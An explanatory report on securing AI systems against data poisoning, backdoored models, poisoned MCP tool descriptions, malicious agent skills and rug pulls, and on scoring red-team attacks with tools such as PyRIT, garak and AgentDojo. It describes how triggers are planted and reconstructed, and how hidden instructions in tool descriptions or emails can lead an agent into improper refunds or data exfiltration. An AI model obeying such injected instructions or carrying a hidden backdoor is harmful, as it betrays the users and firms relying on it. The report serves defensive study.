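Graf and colleagues also trained models on such comments, which favoured one company over its rival. Fine-tuning on clean data removed more of the bias in larger models. Models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while those with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, but they planted a specific rule rather than a general preference and tested larger models. Neither study is enough to conclude that the largest commercial models are safer or more exposed.

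### Vetting a dataset

Source records show where each part of a dataset came from and when someone collected it. This helps identify the parts that strangers could have written, which at the appliance firm include every support ticket. The firm could fine-tune only on tickets from customers with real orders and have someone read every one of those that ended in an unusually large refund.

Hashes protect against changes to data after someone has checked it. Some image datasets consist only of links, and each developer downloads the images separately. An attacker can buy an expired domain that some of the links point to and put different images there, so developers download images the dataset's curators never saw. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images, for roughly $60. If the curators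 publish a hash for each image, the download program can reject replacements, but it will also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing.

Filtering means removing suspicious documents before training. Gibberish is easy to filter out, but Hu and colleagues' most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking forum answers and technical notes that stated the malicious rule as a fact. With the file-path trigger, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 3.2% for poison written as sample conversations. A filter also has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents. If 250 are enough to poison a model, an attacker who plants 25,000 can expect 250 to get past a filter that catches 99%.

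Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of the false claims.

Testing a suspicious batch of data on its own can also mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

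Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every example mentions Michael, training can't separate the effect of the name from that of the task. Adding examples of the same task without the name makes that possible. The number-list experiment requires both models to start from the same weights, but the researchers found the same pattern with archaic bird names, which no model had written. A developer should therefore test a model trained on the full mixture, even if each batch looked harmless on its own.

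### Reconstructing the trigger

A buyer who has only the finished weights can't filter anything, but can try to work out the trigger. Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, does this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored ones often repeat the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
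2. It groups the outputs and picks out strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions. A piece gets a high rank if the model processes it almost separately from the question, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if one of them changes the behaviour enough.

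The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to fragments of it. In one small model, a single token from a trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also set off a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. On the Llama-3.1-8B models with the fixed-sentence backdoor, it detected 83%, while two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, detected 77% and 42%.

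These rates come from a test that covered few kinds of backdoor. The researchers made 39 of the 41 fixed-sentence models themselves, all with the same trigger and the same sentence. The test also included only 13 clean models, which is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 21%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms (0.79¹³).

The first step works less well if the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the subject. Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the tester already knows the harmful action and wants to find which situation causes it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

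### Examining activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input. A tester can train a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the activations that accompany a backdoor. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that such probes could accurately separate normal from malicious behaviour in sleeper agents.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched to French or German after a fixed trigger. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of these features only detected the trigger, and changing them didn't necessarily change the behaviour, but switching off certain others suppressed it.

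Probes are more useful for monitoring a running model than for checking one before use. As Bullwinkel and colleagues note, checking a model before use requires prompts that trigger the backdoor, and a tester who had those would already know that the model was unsafe.

### Comparing a model with its base

If a fine-tuned model's parent is available, a tester can run the same texts through both and look for unusually large differences in their activations. This narrows the search to what changed in fine-tuning. In the Harry Potter experiment, a score based on activation differences ranked the one relevant output second among the 512. The outputs ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so a person would still need to check the results.

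*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for traces of fine-tuning in the weights without running the suspect model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. In two small models, it ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It also produces a ranking for a clean model, so the ranking alone can't show that a backdoor exists. In eight models that Khilar trained to evade the method, the trigger still ranked first in some parts of the weights, but no longer in the overall ranking.

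Comparing the appliance firm's fine-tuned model with the open-weight model the firm downloaded won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the download, because the fine-tuned version probably has it too.

### What an alarm is worth

Nobody knows what share of published models have backdoors. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 do, and that a scanner catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of clean models.

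| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

Backdoored models, like malicious files, are so rare that only 9 of the 109 alarms, about 8%, are real. If the false-alarm rate were 21%, which the test of Microsoft's scanner can't rule out, there would be about 2,100 false alarms instead of 100.

A "not flagged" result is more informative. It lowers the chance that a given model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, as long as the backdoor is a kind the scanner can detect.

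A second scanner with the same error rates would confirm about eight of the nine real alarms and only one of the hundred false ones, if its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's. They won't be independent if both scanners look for similar signs. A reconstructed trigger is better evidence than a second alarm, because an analyst can type it in and see what the model does.

### Backdoors that no test can find

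*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no test can find them in a practical amount of time. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

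One of their constructions works on any classifier. The company adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the small changes to the application, and a valid signature flips the decision. If nobody can forge signatures, a tester who only sends inputs can't find any input for which the altered classifier and the original give different decisions. This guarantee doesn't cover a tester who can read the weights.

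Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, which holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data, but only for two simple training methods. Both methods start by drawing random numbers, and the dishonest company draws them from a distribution that looks random but hides a pattern. To detect the pattern, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve in practice. For one method, the problem involves lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and for the other it is finding a hidden, fully connected group of nodes in a large random network.

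Neither result shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor this well from a tester who has a language model's weights. The attacker also has to control the training or the finished model, which someone who posts comments on the web can't do. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit for attackers who can only poison data.

Kaneko assumes that the trigger rule enters training only through examples marked as triggering or not. If training on them produces a working backdoor, the resulting model can distinguish triggers from other inputs. A defender with the same number of marked examples from the same source can repeat the training and recover the rule. An attacker can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples. The defender still has to find examples of the trigger, and the proof covers reconstructing a rule, not detecting that one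 exists.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to disable a backdoor without detecting it. A client can demand proof that the company training its model followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers the company didn't choose. This suits a company that only rents out computers, but it is much harder when the client is also paying for the company's expertise. A client can also add random noise to each input to disrupt the hidden signal, but it must know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and too much noise makes the classifier useless. Further training is less promising, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

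### When the training data are secret

The appliance firm can't inspect the data behind either of its models, but it can ask the makers for evidence of how they handled that data.

| Question | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | The share from each type of source, with dates, even if the full list is secret |
| Did the data change between checking and training? | Hashes that the maker compared at download and again before training |
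| How well do the filters work? | The share of deliberately planted test documents that they caught |
| Did anyone scan the finished model? | The method, its error rates, and the number and kinds of models behind those rates |
| What happens if you find poison later? | A contractual duty to tell customers which versions it affects |

The firm can't verify most of these answers. An independent auditor who sees the data under a confidentiality agreement could check some of them, and the contract could make the maker liable for false statements. For the open-weight model, the firm can also run a scanner itself.

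A code review gives a much firmer result than a check of a model, because a developer can delete the faulty line and test that the fault is gone. The nearest equivalent in a model is recovering the trigger phrase. This proves that something is wrong and lets the firm block that phrase, but variations may still work, and no one can simply delete the backdoor from the weights. A developer who still has the training data can search it for the trigger, remove the poisoned documents and retrain the model. For poisoned support tickets, the firm would repeat its own fine-tuning. If the poison was in the pretraining data, only the model's maker can retrain it, and the firm will probably have to switch to another model.

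## Vetting the tools, servers and skills that agents load

An agent whose model has no backdoor can still pick up harmful instructions from the components around it. When the appliance firm's agent connects to the outside developer's mail server, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs for each tool. The agent's program copies all of this into the prompt. If the model calls a tool, the server runs its own code, and the agent's program adds the result to the prompt too.

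The outside developer's text therefore reaches the model both before and after a call. A library's documentation doesn't affect the programs that use the library, but a model may follow instructions in a tool's description even if it never calls that tool. For example, a mail-search tool's description could say that the agent must email a copy of the order to a certain address before issuing any refund. The model may obey even though the refund tool is on the firm's own server and its code is fine, because it reads all the descriptions together. Security researchers call this attack tool poisoning.

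Agent skills carry the same risk. A skill is usually a folder with an instruction file called SKILL.md and sometimes a few scripts. The model reads the instructions, and the scripts run on the user's machine with the user's privileges.

### Components that change after approval

An attacker can also carry out a "rug pull", running a server that behaves well until people trust it and then changing its descriptions, code or address. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reports that current agent programs don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

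*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry and found that 40.6% had at least one "silent" change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed. Most of these servers had new descriptions, which may only have improved the wording. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an agent can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

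The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so these figures cover only each server's public listing. A developer can rewrite the tool descriptions that the model reads, and the registry won't record the change.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. The registry records when developers publish versions, not when users install them, so this doesn't justify Kraishan's conclusion that a typical review at installation is out of date the same day. Many of these early changes may be corrections to new listings.

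### MCP servers on the open internet

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a preprint by an independent security researcher, tested MCP servers that anyone can reach over the internet. Padilla gathered candidate addresses in July 2026 from eleven sources, including certificate records, code-sharing sites, package registries, MCP directories and internet-wide scanners. He sent each address the protocol's opening message, and over four runs 640 different servers gave a valid answer. He ran the full set of tests on 414 of them, checked the results by hand, and reported 68 flaws to the developers.

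Of the 464 servers that answered on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) didn't answer on 24 July. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as test servers and developers' laptops. The scan may account for part of it, since the number of confirmed servers had jumped from 140 to 464 in the three days before 21 July. Either way, a security team can't rely on a list of servers that is a few days old.

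Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to let a program act on their accounts without giving it their passwords. Some of these servers required a fixed key instead, so they weren't open to everyone. In the one run that counted fully open servers, 106 of 464 (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential. Some servers also lack OAuth by design, such as one that gives out weather forecasts and has no accounts to protect. Padilla also left out servers that rejected his opening message for lack of credentials, which skewed the sample.

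*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) gives a better estimate. Of the 7,973 live servers it found, 40.55% had no authentication, 29.00% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. About 70% therefore lacked OAuth, well below Padilla's figure. In a random sample of the servers without authentication, most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

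A server that uses OAuth can still be unsafe if its developers set OAuth up badly. Developers can't know in advance which agents will connect, so many let any program register itself and choose the address where login results are sent. An attacker can register his own address and send a victim a login link. If the victim approves the request, the attacker receives a code that he can exchange for access to the victim's account. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, and 96.6% had weaknesses in registration. But they tested only servers that allowed this kind of registration, and excluded 316 because strict corporate access controls kept the researchers out, so the test probably missed the best-protected servers.

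### Familiar flaws and new ones

Most of the flaws in Padilla's results would be familiar to anyone who tests websites. The table shows how many of the 414 servers his program flagged for each type of flaw. It omits authentication, malformed messages and supply chain indicators.

| Flaw | Servers flagged | How it works | Familiar from web security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 47 | Instructions to the model in a tool's definition | No |
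| Command injection, including SQL injection | 38 | The server runs part of an input as a command | Yes |
| Server-side request forgery | 29 | An attacker makes the server fetch an internal address | Yes |
| Manipulated resource addresses, including path traversal | 24 | A crafted path leads to files outside the permitted folder | Yes, though MCP adds new places to put the path |
| Prompt injection | 22 | A tool's output or template carries instructions to the model | No |
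| Exposed tokens | 18 | A response contains a login token or key | Yes |

These are automated alarms, and Padilla had not yet measured how many are false. The tool poisoning figure looks especially doubtful as a count of malicious servers. His program searched descriptions for suspicious phrases, but it also sent servers an invented tool definition and checked whether it came back in a later response. A harmless server that repeats its input could trigger this alarm. Kraishan searched the tool descriptions in the source code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions and found none. His search patterns would miss disguised instructions, but openly poisoned tools appear to be very rare in the official registry.

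Padilla describes three cases in detail, two involving old flaws and one involving a new one. In the first, SQL injection made a document-search tool return far more than it should. In the second, a tool that fetches web pages accepted the address of an internal Amazon service that can provide cloud credentials. The request took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a control address. The delay suggests that the server tried to reach the service, but Padilla deliberately retrieved nothing, so the test doesn't prove that an attacker could have obtained the credentials.

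In the third case, a server inserted users' text into the template for its model's instructions, so text that imitated the start of a new set of instructions changed how the model behaved. The developers fixed all three flaws, but the fixes aren't equally strong. A list of permitted addresses stops the web-page tool from reaching the internal service. Removing the characters that separate sections of a template blocks this attack, but the attacker's words still reach the model.

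### How many skills are malicious

Malicious skills are much better documented than malicious MCP servers. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public directories in January 2026 and found suspicious patterns in the code or instructions of 4,287. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious. Two reviewers then confirmed 157 as malicious, meaning that they stole credentials or data, ran outside code, exceeded their stated purpose or manipulated the agent, and that this looked deliberate. One was an email skill that secretly sent the attacker a copy of every message.

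Other studies used different definitions. *MalSkills* (2026) counted skills that reviewers judged malicious after an automated scan. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) distinguished openly offensive security tools from skills that hide a harmful function. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed cases by hand in an old copy of ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reported a count by Koi Security during ClawHavoc, an early 2026 campaign that used skills to spread password-stealing software.

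| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | Harmful behaviour during a test run, confirmed by two reviewers |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | Malicious on manual review, out of 620 flagged |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 | Harmful function hidden in a useful-looking skill, in a reviewed sample of those flagged |
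| *Technical Report* | An old copy of ClawHub | 76 | Malware, data theft and similar, confirmed by hand |
| Koi Security, in Bhardwaj | 2,857 | 341 | Malicious skills, 335 of them from ClawHavoc |

The rates of malicious skills range from about one in 1,650 in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, where people reviewed only a sample of the flagged skills, to one in eight for Koi Security. Most of the difference comes from a single campaign, whose operators uploaded hundreds of skills to one marketplace. By mid-February, Koi Security had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 8%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure of more than 800, "roughly 20% of the registry". That percentage implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, so Cisco and Koi Security must have used different totals.

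All of these counts are probably too low. Liu and colleagues ran each skill for at most 60 seconds at a time. When they re-examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 93.2% contained triggers that the test had not set off. Estimates based only on risky-looking features are too high. An earlier study found such features in 26.1% of skills but couldn't distinguish attacks from careless programming.

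Liu and colleagues also found that 84.2% of the 632 weaknesses in the malicious skills were in SKILL.md files and 8.5% were in scripts. SKILL.md files can contain commands as well as prose, and the most common weakness was downloading and running outside code. Techniques that manipulate the agent through its instructions made up only 33.1%. So although the researchers describe SKILL.md files as a natural-language attack surface that package registries don't have, a conventional scanner could find much of the malicious content if it also scanned those files.

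*MalSkillBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 703 malicious skills, most of which used methods already known from malicious software packages. A few used new methods, including one that installed a hook in the agent itself, so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code even if the user never used the skill again.

### Scanning code and descriptions

A scanner can examine a skill's scripts or an MCP server's source code much as it would an ordinary package, and it makes similar mistakes. Kraishan checked 294 of his scanner's alarms by hand. Alarms about dependencies without a fixed version, which are easy to recognise, were correct 93% of the time, but those about command injection were correct only 17% of the time because the scanner couldn't tell whether an input would ever reach a command. If a server runs on its developer's machine, a firm using it may have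 no code to scan, and any published source may differ from what is running.

Scanners for skills often disagree. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub listings: a language model, a static analyser, and VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings (39%), but all three flagged only 446. Blocking every listing that any scanner flags would therefore remove more than a third of them, while blocking only those that all three flag would let through anything that one scanner missed.

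The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry had classed as malicious, while SkillSpector, a scanner that partly relies on a language model, flagged 6.8%. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills classed only as suspicious. It looks for problems such as excessive permissions, which a malware scanner does not check for.

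Package vetting has no real counterpart to reading descriptions for hidden instructions. A filter for known phrases misses reworded ones. A language model can recognise more variations, but it has to read the attacker's text and may follow the instructions in it. The appliance firm has only two MCP servers, so someone could read every description. That person would need to see the raw text, because attackers also hide instructions in comments and invisible characters.

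### Pinning versions

Developers often pin ordinary packages by recording an exact version and a hash. Pinning works equally well for a skill or a server that runs on the firm's own machine. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, writes such a record for all of an agent's skills and their dependencies.

Pinning protects only what is in the file. If a skill downloads a script each time it runs, an attacker can change the script without affecting the hash. For a remote server, the firm can pin the address and the tool descriptions, but not the code. Kraishan recommends that agents record the address at first use and alert the user if it changes.

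*ProbeID* (2026) goes further by testing what a tool does. It records a tool's answers to test calls when the firm approves it, then repeats the test before an agent uses it. In one case, a tool's behaviour had changed although its pinned version had not. In a simulated rug pull across 16 tasks, this check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. It can't catch a server that behaves normally for test calls and maliciously for others. Harmless changes can also look suspicious, as when one tool's answers changed because of the computer running the measurements rather than the server.

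Nobody has established how often to recheck live tools. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed registry descriptions for 89 days and found that focusing rechecks on servers that had changed before missed too many later changes. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text the reviewer saw and rechecking every server from time to time.

### Curated registries

A firm can also restrict its agents to components from a registry that screens them. This helps, but *MalSkills* found 262 of its 400 malicious skills in three registries that claimed to have security checks. Ordinary software registries have the same problem. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that 74.8% of malicious packages on PyPI, Python's main registry, reached users. But Kraishan says the MCP registry largely lacks safeguards that older registries have, such as signatures, build records and automated malware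 reviews.

Choosing popular servers is a poor substitute for screening them. Kraishan's scanner raised a serious alarm for 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers, compared with 11.1% of all servers. Silent changes were more informative than popularity, as servers with such changes had about three times the odds of a serious alarm. This is probably because silent changes and serious alarms are both signs of careless development.

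### What a proof about permissions covers

If a skill declares what it needs, a program can compare the declaration with the skill's contents. Bhardwaj's SkillFortify uses four levels of access (none, read, write and admin) for each of eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and the command shell. It searches the skill for web addresses, commands and similar features, and infers the level each requires. If the inferred level is higher than the declared one, it reports a violation.

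Suppose the appliance firm installs a skill for summarising complaints that declares read access to the network. One of its scripts sends data to a website, so SkillFortify infers write access and reports a violation. If it finds no violations, Bhardwaj proves that the following holds for every resource:

actual access ≤ inferred access ≤ declared access

The program checks the second inequality directly. The first is harder to establish because it holds only if the program recognises every operation in the skill. Bhardwaj acknowledges that SkillFortify can miss a command that the skill assembles from fragments as it runs, and the proof doesn't cover such commands. SkillFortify also checks the skill only before installation. Bhardwaj describes a sandbox that would enforce the declared limits at run time, but hasn't built it.

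SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious skills in a test and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. Simple pattern matching found all 250, so the proof deserves little credit. Bhardwaj also used artificial skills for the whole test, and the harmless ones contained nothing suspicious, whereas real skills often run commands and contact websites. SkillFortify caught none of the eight cases of dependency confusion, in which a public skill has the same name as a company's private one. Detecting those requires a list of the company's private skill names, which isn't in the skill.

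Even a complete proof would only limit what a skill can reach, not what it does with that access. The mail server needs permission to send email, so it could still copy a customer's complaint to a fraudster. Checking permissions would still improve on conventional vetting, because ordinary package managers such as npm and pip don't check them at all. But MCP servers don't declare the permissions they need, so for now a firm would have to write the declarations itself.

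The proof also excludes natural-language instructions, because they don't fix the set of operations an agent might perform. A program's code does, so an analyser can, in principle, account for all of them. Given the instruction "keep our partners informed of serious complaints", one model might ignore it, another might email the complaint to an address elsewhere in the skill, and the same model might do either on different days. The instruction might also be legitimate, depending on who the partners are. The firm can't prove that its agent will interpret it safely, but it can block email to any address other than the customer's.

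## How attacks on models and agents are simulated and scored

The appliance firm can't prove how its agent will interpret an instruction in a customer's email, but it can send the agent hostile emails and see how the agent responds. One improper refund shows that an attack can work. To learn how often the attack works, or whether a new version of the agent is safer than the old one, the firm has to count successes and failures, and the result depends heavily on how the firm counts them.

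### A simulation step by step

1. **State the harm.** The firm names an outcome that someone can check, such as "the agent refunds an order that doesn't qualify". "The agent behaves badly" is too vague to score.
2. **Fix the attacker's access.** The firm might assume a fraudster who can send 100 emails but can't see the agent's standing instructions. Because the main model is open-weight, he can also practise on a copy of the original.
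3. **Choose the channel.** Hostile text can reach a model in a user's message, in a document the agent retrieves or in the result of a tool call. At the appliance firm, emails arrive as results from the mail server's tools.
4. **Generate attempts.** Testers write attacks by hand, take them from published collections, or alter existing ones by translating or encoding them. They can also have a second model write attacks and revise them after each failure.
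5. **Run them.** The firm uses a copy of the agent with invented customers and no real money. It restores the data after each attempt so that one attempt can't affect the next, and logs the model version and settings.
6. **Judge the outcomes.** A person, a fixed rule or another model decides whether the harm occurred.
7. **Change something and repeat.** The firm reruns the old attempts and adds new ones designed to get around the change. The new ones are adaptive attacks, and without them the firm learns only that it has stopped the attacks it already knew about.

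### What PyRIT and garak automate

PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source tool for attack simulation. Version 1.1.0 came out in September 2026, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*. A tester gives PyRIT a list of goals and connects it to a target. PyRIT can reword or encode each prompt, send it, score the answer and store everything in a database. In a longer attack, a second model uses each answer to write the next message.

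Early versions of PyRIT scored answers by looking for fixed strings, such as a password or the word "Sorry". Song (2026) explains in *Scoring Scorers* that this was too crude for more complicated tests, so PyRIT's developers began using a language model as the judge. A multi-turn attack stops when the judge scores it as having reached its goal.

NVIDIA's garak works more like a conventional scanner. *garak* (2024) compares it to Nmap, which finds machines on a network by sending packets and analysing the replies. Garak has "probes" that send prompts to a model and "detectors" that check its answers for signs of failure. The probes cover jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse), prompt injection, data leaks and other weaknesses. PyRIT 1.0 adopted some of garak's techniques, so the two tools now overlap.

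| Step | What the tools do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| State the harm | Offer standard scenarios and probes | Decide which outcomes would hurt this organisation |
| Fix access and channel | Connect to common model services and web addresses | Set the attacker's limits and connect anything unusual |
| Generate attempts | Send stored prompts, alter them, write follow-ups | Choose and update the attacks, and pick a model willing to write them |
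| Run | Send thousands of prompts and log the answers | Build the test copy and record what the agent does |
| Judge | Apply a rule or a model judge | Check the judge against human decisions |
| Repeat | Rerun the same tests after each change | Decide what to change and how an attacker would respond |

The table draws partly on *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that apparently tested a version of PyRIT before 1.0. The review found that PyRIT could prompt an agent to misuse a tool and score the written reply, but couldn't observe whether the agent had called the tool or track the agent's internal state. A tester therefore has to combine PyRIT's log with records from the agent and its tools.

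### Testing an agent instead of a model

In a test of a bare model, the tester sends text and judges the text that comes back. For the appliance firm, this can count a failed attack as a success, as when the model writes a refund request that the order server then rejects. It can also miss a successful attack, as when the agent sends a refusal after issuing the refund. In a test of the whole agent, the tester can check the order database instead.

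*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of such tests, with four simulated environments: an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each contains invented data and the tools to read or change it.

A test case pairs a user task with an injection task. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants it to send money to the attacker's account. The environment has placeholders where outsiders could plausibly have written something, such as the body of an email. The attack text goes into one or more of them. The agent receives only the user's request and has to find and use the right tools itself, so it may read the attack text while working on the task.

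The first version combined 97 user tasks with the injection tasks for the same environment, giving 629 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number at over 900.

AgentDojo gives separate scores for usefulness and security:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effects.
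- Targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

An agent that ignored every email would get a perfect security score but be useless for customer service. Debenedetti and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they tested a filter meant to detect injected instructions. The filter stopped many attacks, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

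An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it is incompetent. In the 2024 tests, weaker models were often harder to attack, probably because they couldn't carry out the attacker's task even when they tried. AgentDojo lets testers check for this by giving the agent the injection task as an ordinary request. If the agent fails then too, its failure under attack is weak evidence that it is secure.

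AgentDojo measures success with short programs that inspect the environment after each run, for instance to check whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. The programs give consistent results, but they check only for the outcomes specified in them. One injection task required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. The agent often did one but never both, so the attack's success rate was 0%.

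State checks also can't score harm that consists only of words, such as false advice about a customer's legal rights. Testers still need people or model judges for that. The UK government's AI Security Institute says scoring programs in Inspect, its testing tool, can call a model or examine the isolated environment in which the agent ran.

AgentDojo's tasks are simpler than much real work. *StepGuard* (2026) uses both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Some third-party instructions in AgentDyn are helpful, so an agent can't pass just by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document.

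### What an attack success rate counts

Published attack success rates usually give the share of goals the attacker reached, rather than the share of attempts that worked, and researchers differ on how many attempts each goal gets (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*). To interpret a rate, a reader needs to know what counted as success, which goals the testers chose and what the attacker could do.

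A published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model reported a success rate of 89% for the newer method and 31% for the older one. This doesn't show that the newer method is better, because it generated 392 answers to each harmful request and picked the most promising one for the judge, while the older method generated a single answer. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, it has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

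Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition alone. They sent each of 160 unaltered requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times, with its answers set to be more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and Llama 2 is an old model. Still, anyone who claims a high success rate for a new attack given 50 tries should show that it beats sending the plain request 50 times.

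The choice of goals can also inflate a rate. That set of 160 requests was supposed to break AI companies' rules, but it included questions such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy to answer. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

Small changes to an attack's wording can also affect its success rate. In AgentDojo's tests of GPT-4o, an injected message that addressed neither the model nor the user by name succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Adding both correct names raised this to 47.7%, but using the wrong name for either cut it to about 23%. When Debenedetti and colleagues counted a case as a success if any of four differently worded attacks worked, the rate was higher than for the best single wording. A low rate with one wording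 may therefore only reflect the tester's poor choice of wording.

Testers must also decide how to count runs that crash. With 20 successes and 20 crashes in 100 runs, the attack success rate is 20% if crashes count as failed attacks and 25% if the tester leaves them out. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect scores an empty answer as zero and keeps it in the total, but records a crash during scoring as an error.

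### How many tries are enough

Suppose an attack has the same chance p of succeeding on every try, and the tries are independent. The chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At the appliance firm, an email that wins an improper refund 2% of the time would probably look harmless in a short test. But a fraudster who sends it 100 times has about an 87% chance of getting at least one refund (1 − 0.98^100).

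If the firm tries an attack 300 times and it never succeeds, the firm can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of tries.

At the 1% bound, the fraudster would have about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries (1 − 0.99^100). To be 95% confident that his chance over 100 tries is at most 5%, the firm would have to show that the rate per try is below about 0.05%, which takes roughly 5,800 tries without a success. A program can run that many tries, but people can't review all the transcripts in detail.

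Whether a 63% chance is acceptable depends on the harm. A firm that caps refunds at £20 might tolerate it, while a bank whose agent can empty an account shouldn't.

### When tries are not independent

The formula often fails because attacks differ in how likely they are to work. For example, 100 different fraudulent emails might have an average success rate of 2% per try. If each email has a 2% chance, sending each one 100 times should produce at least one refund for about 87 of them. But if two of the emails always work and the other 98 never do, the average is still 2%, and sending each one 100 times will produce refunds for only two.

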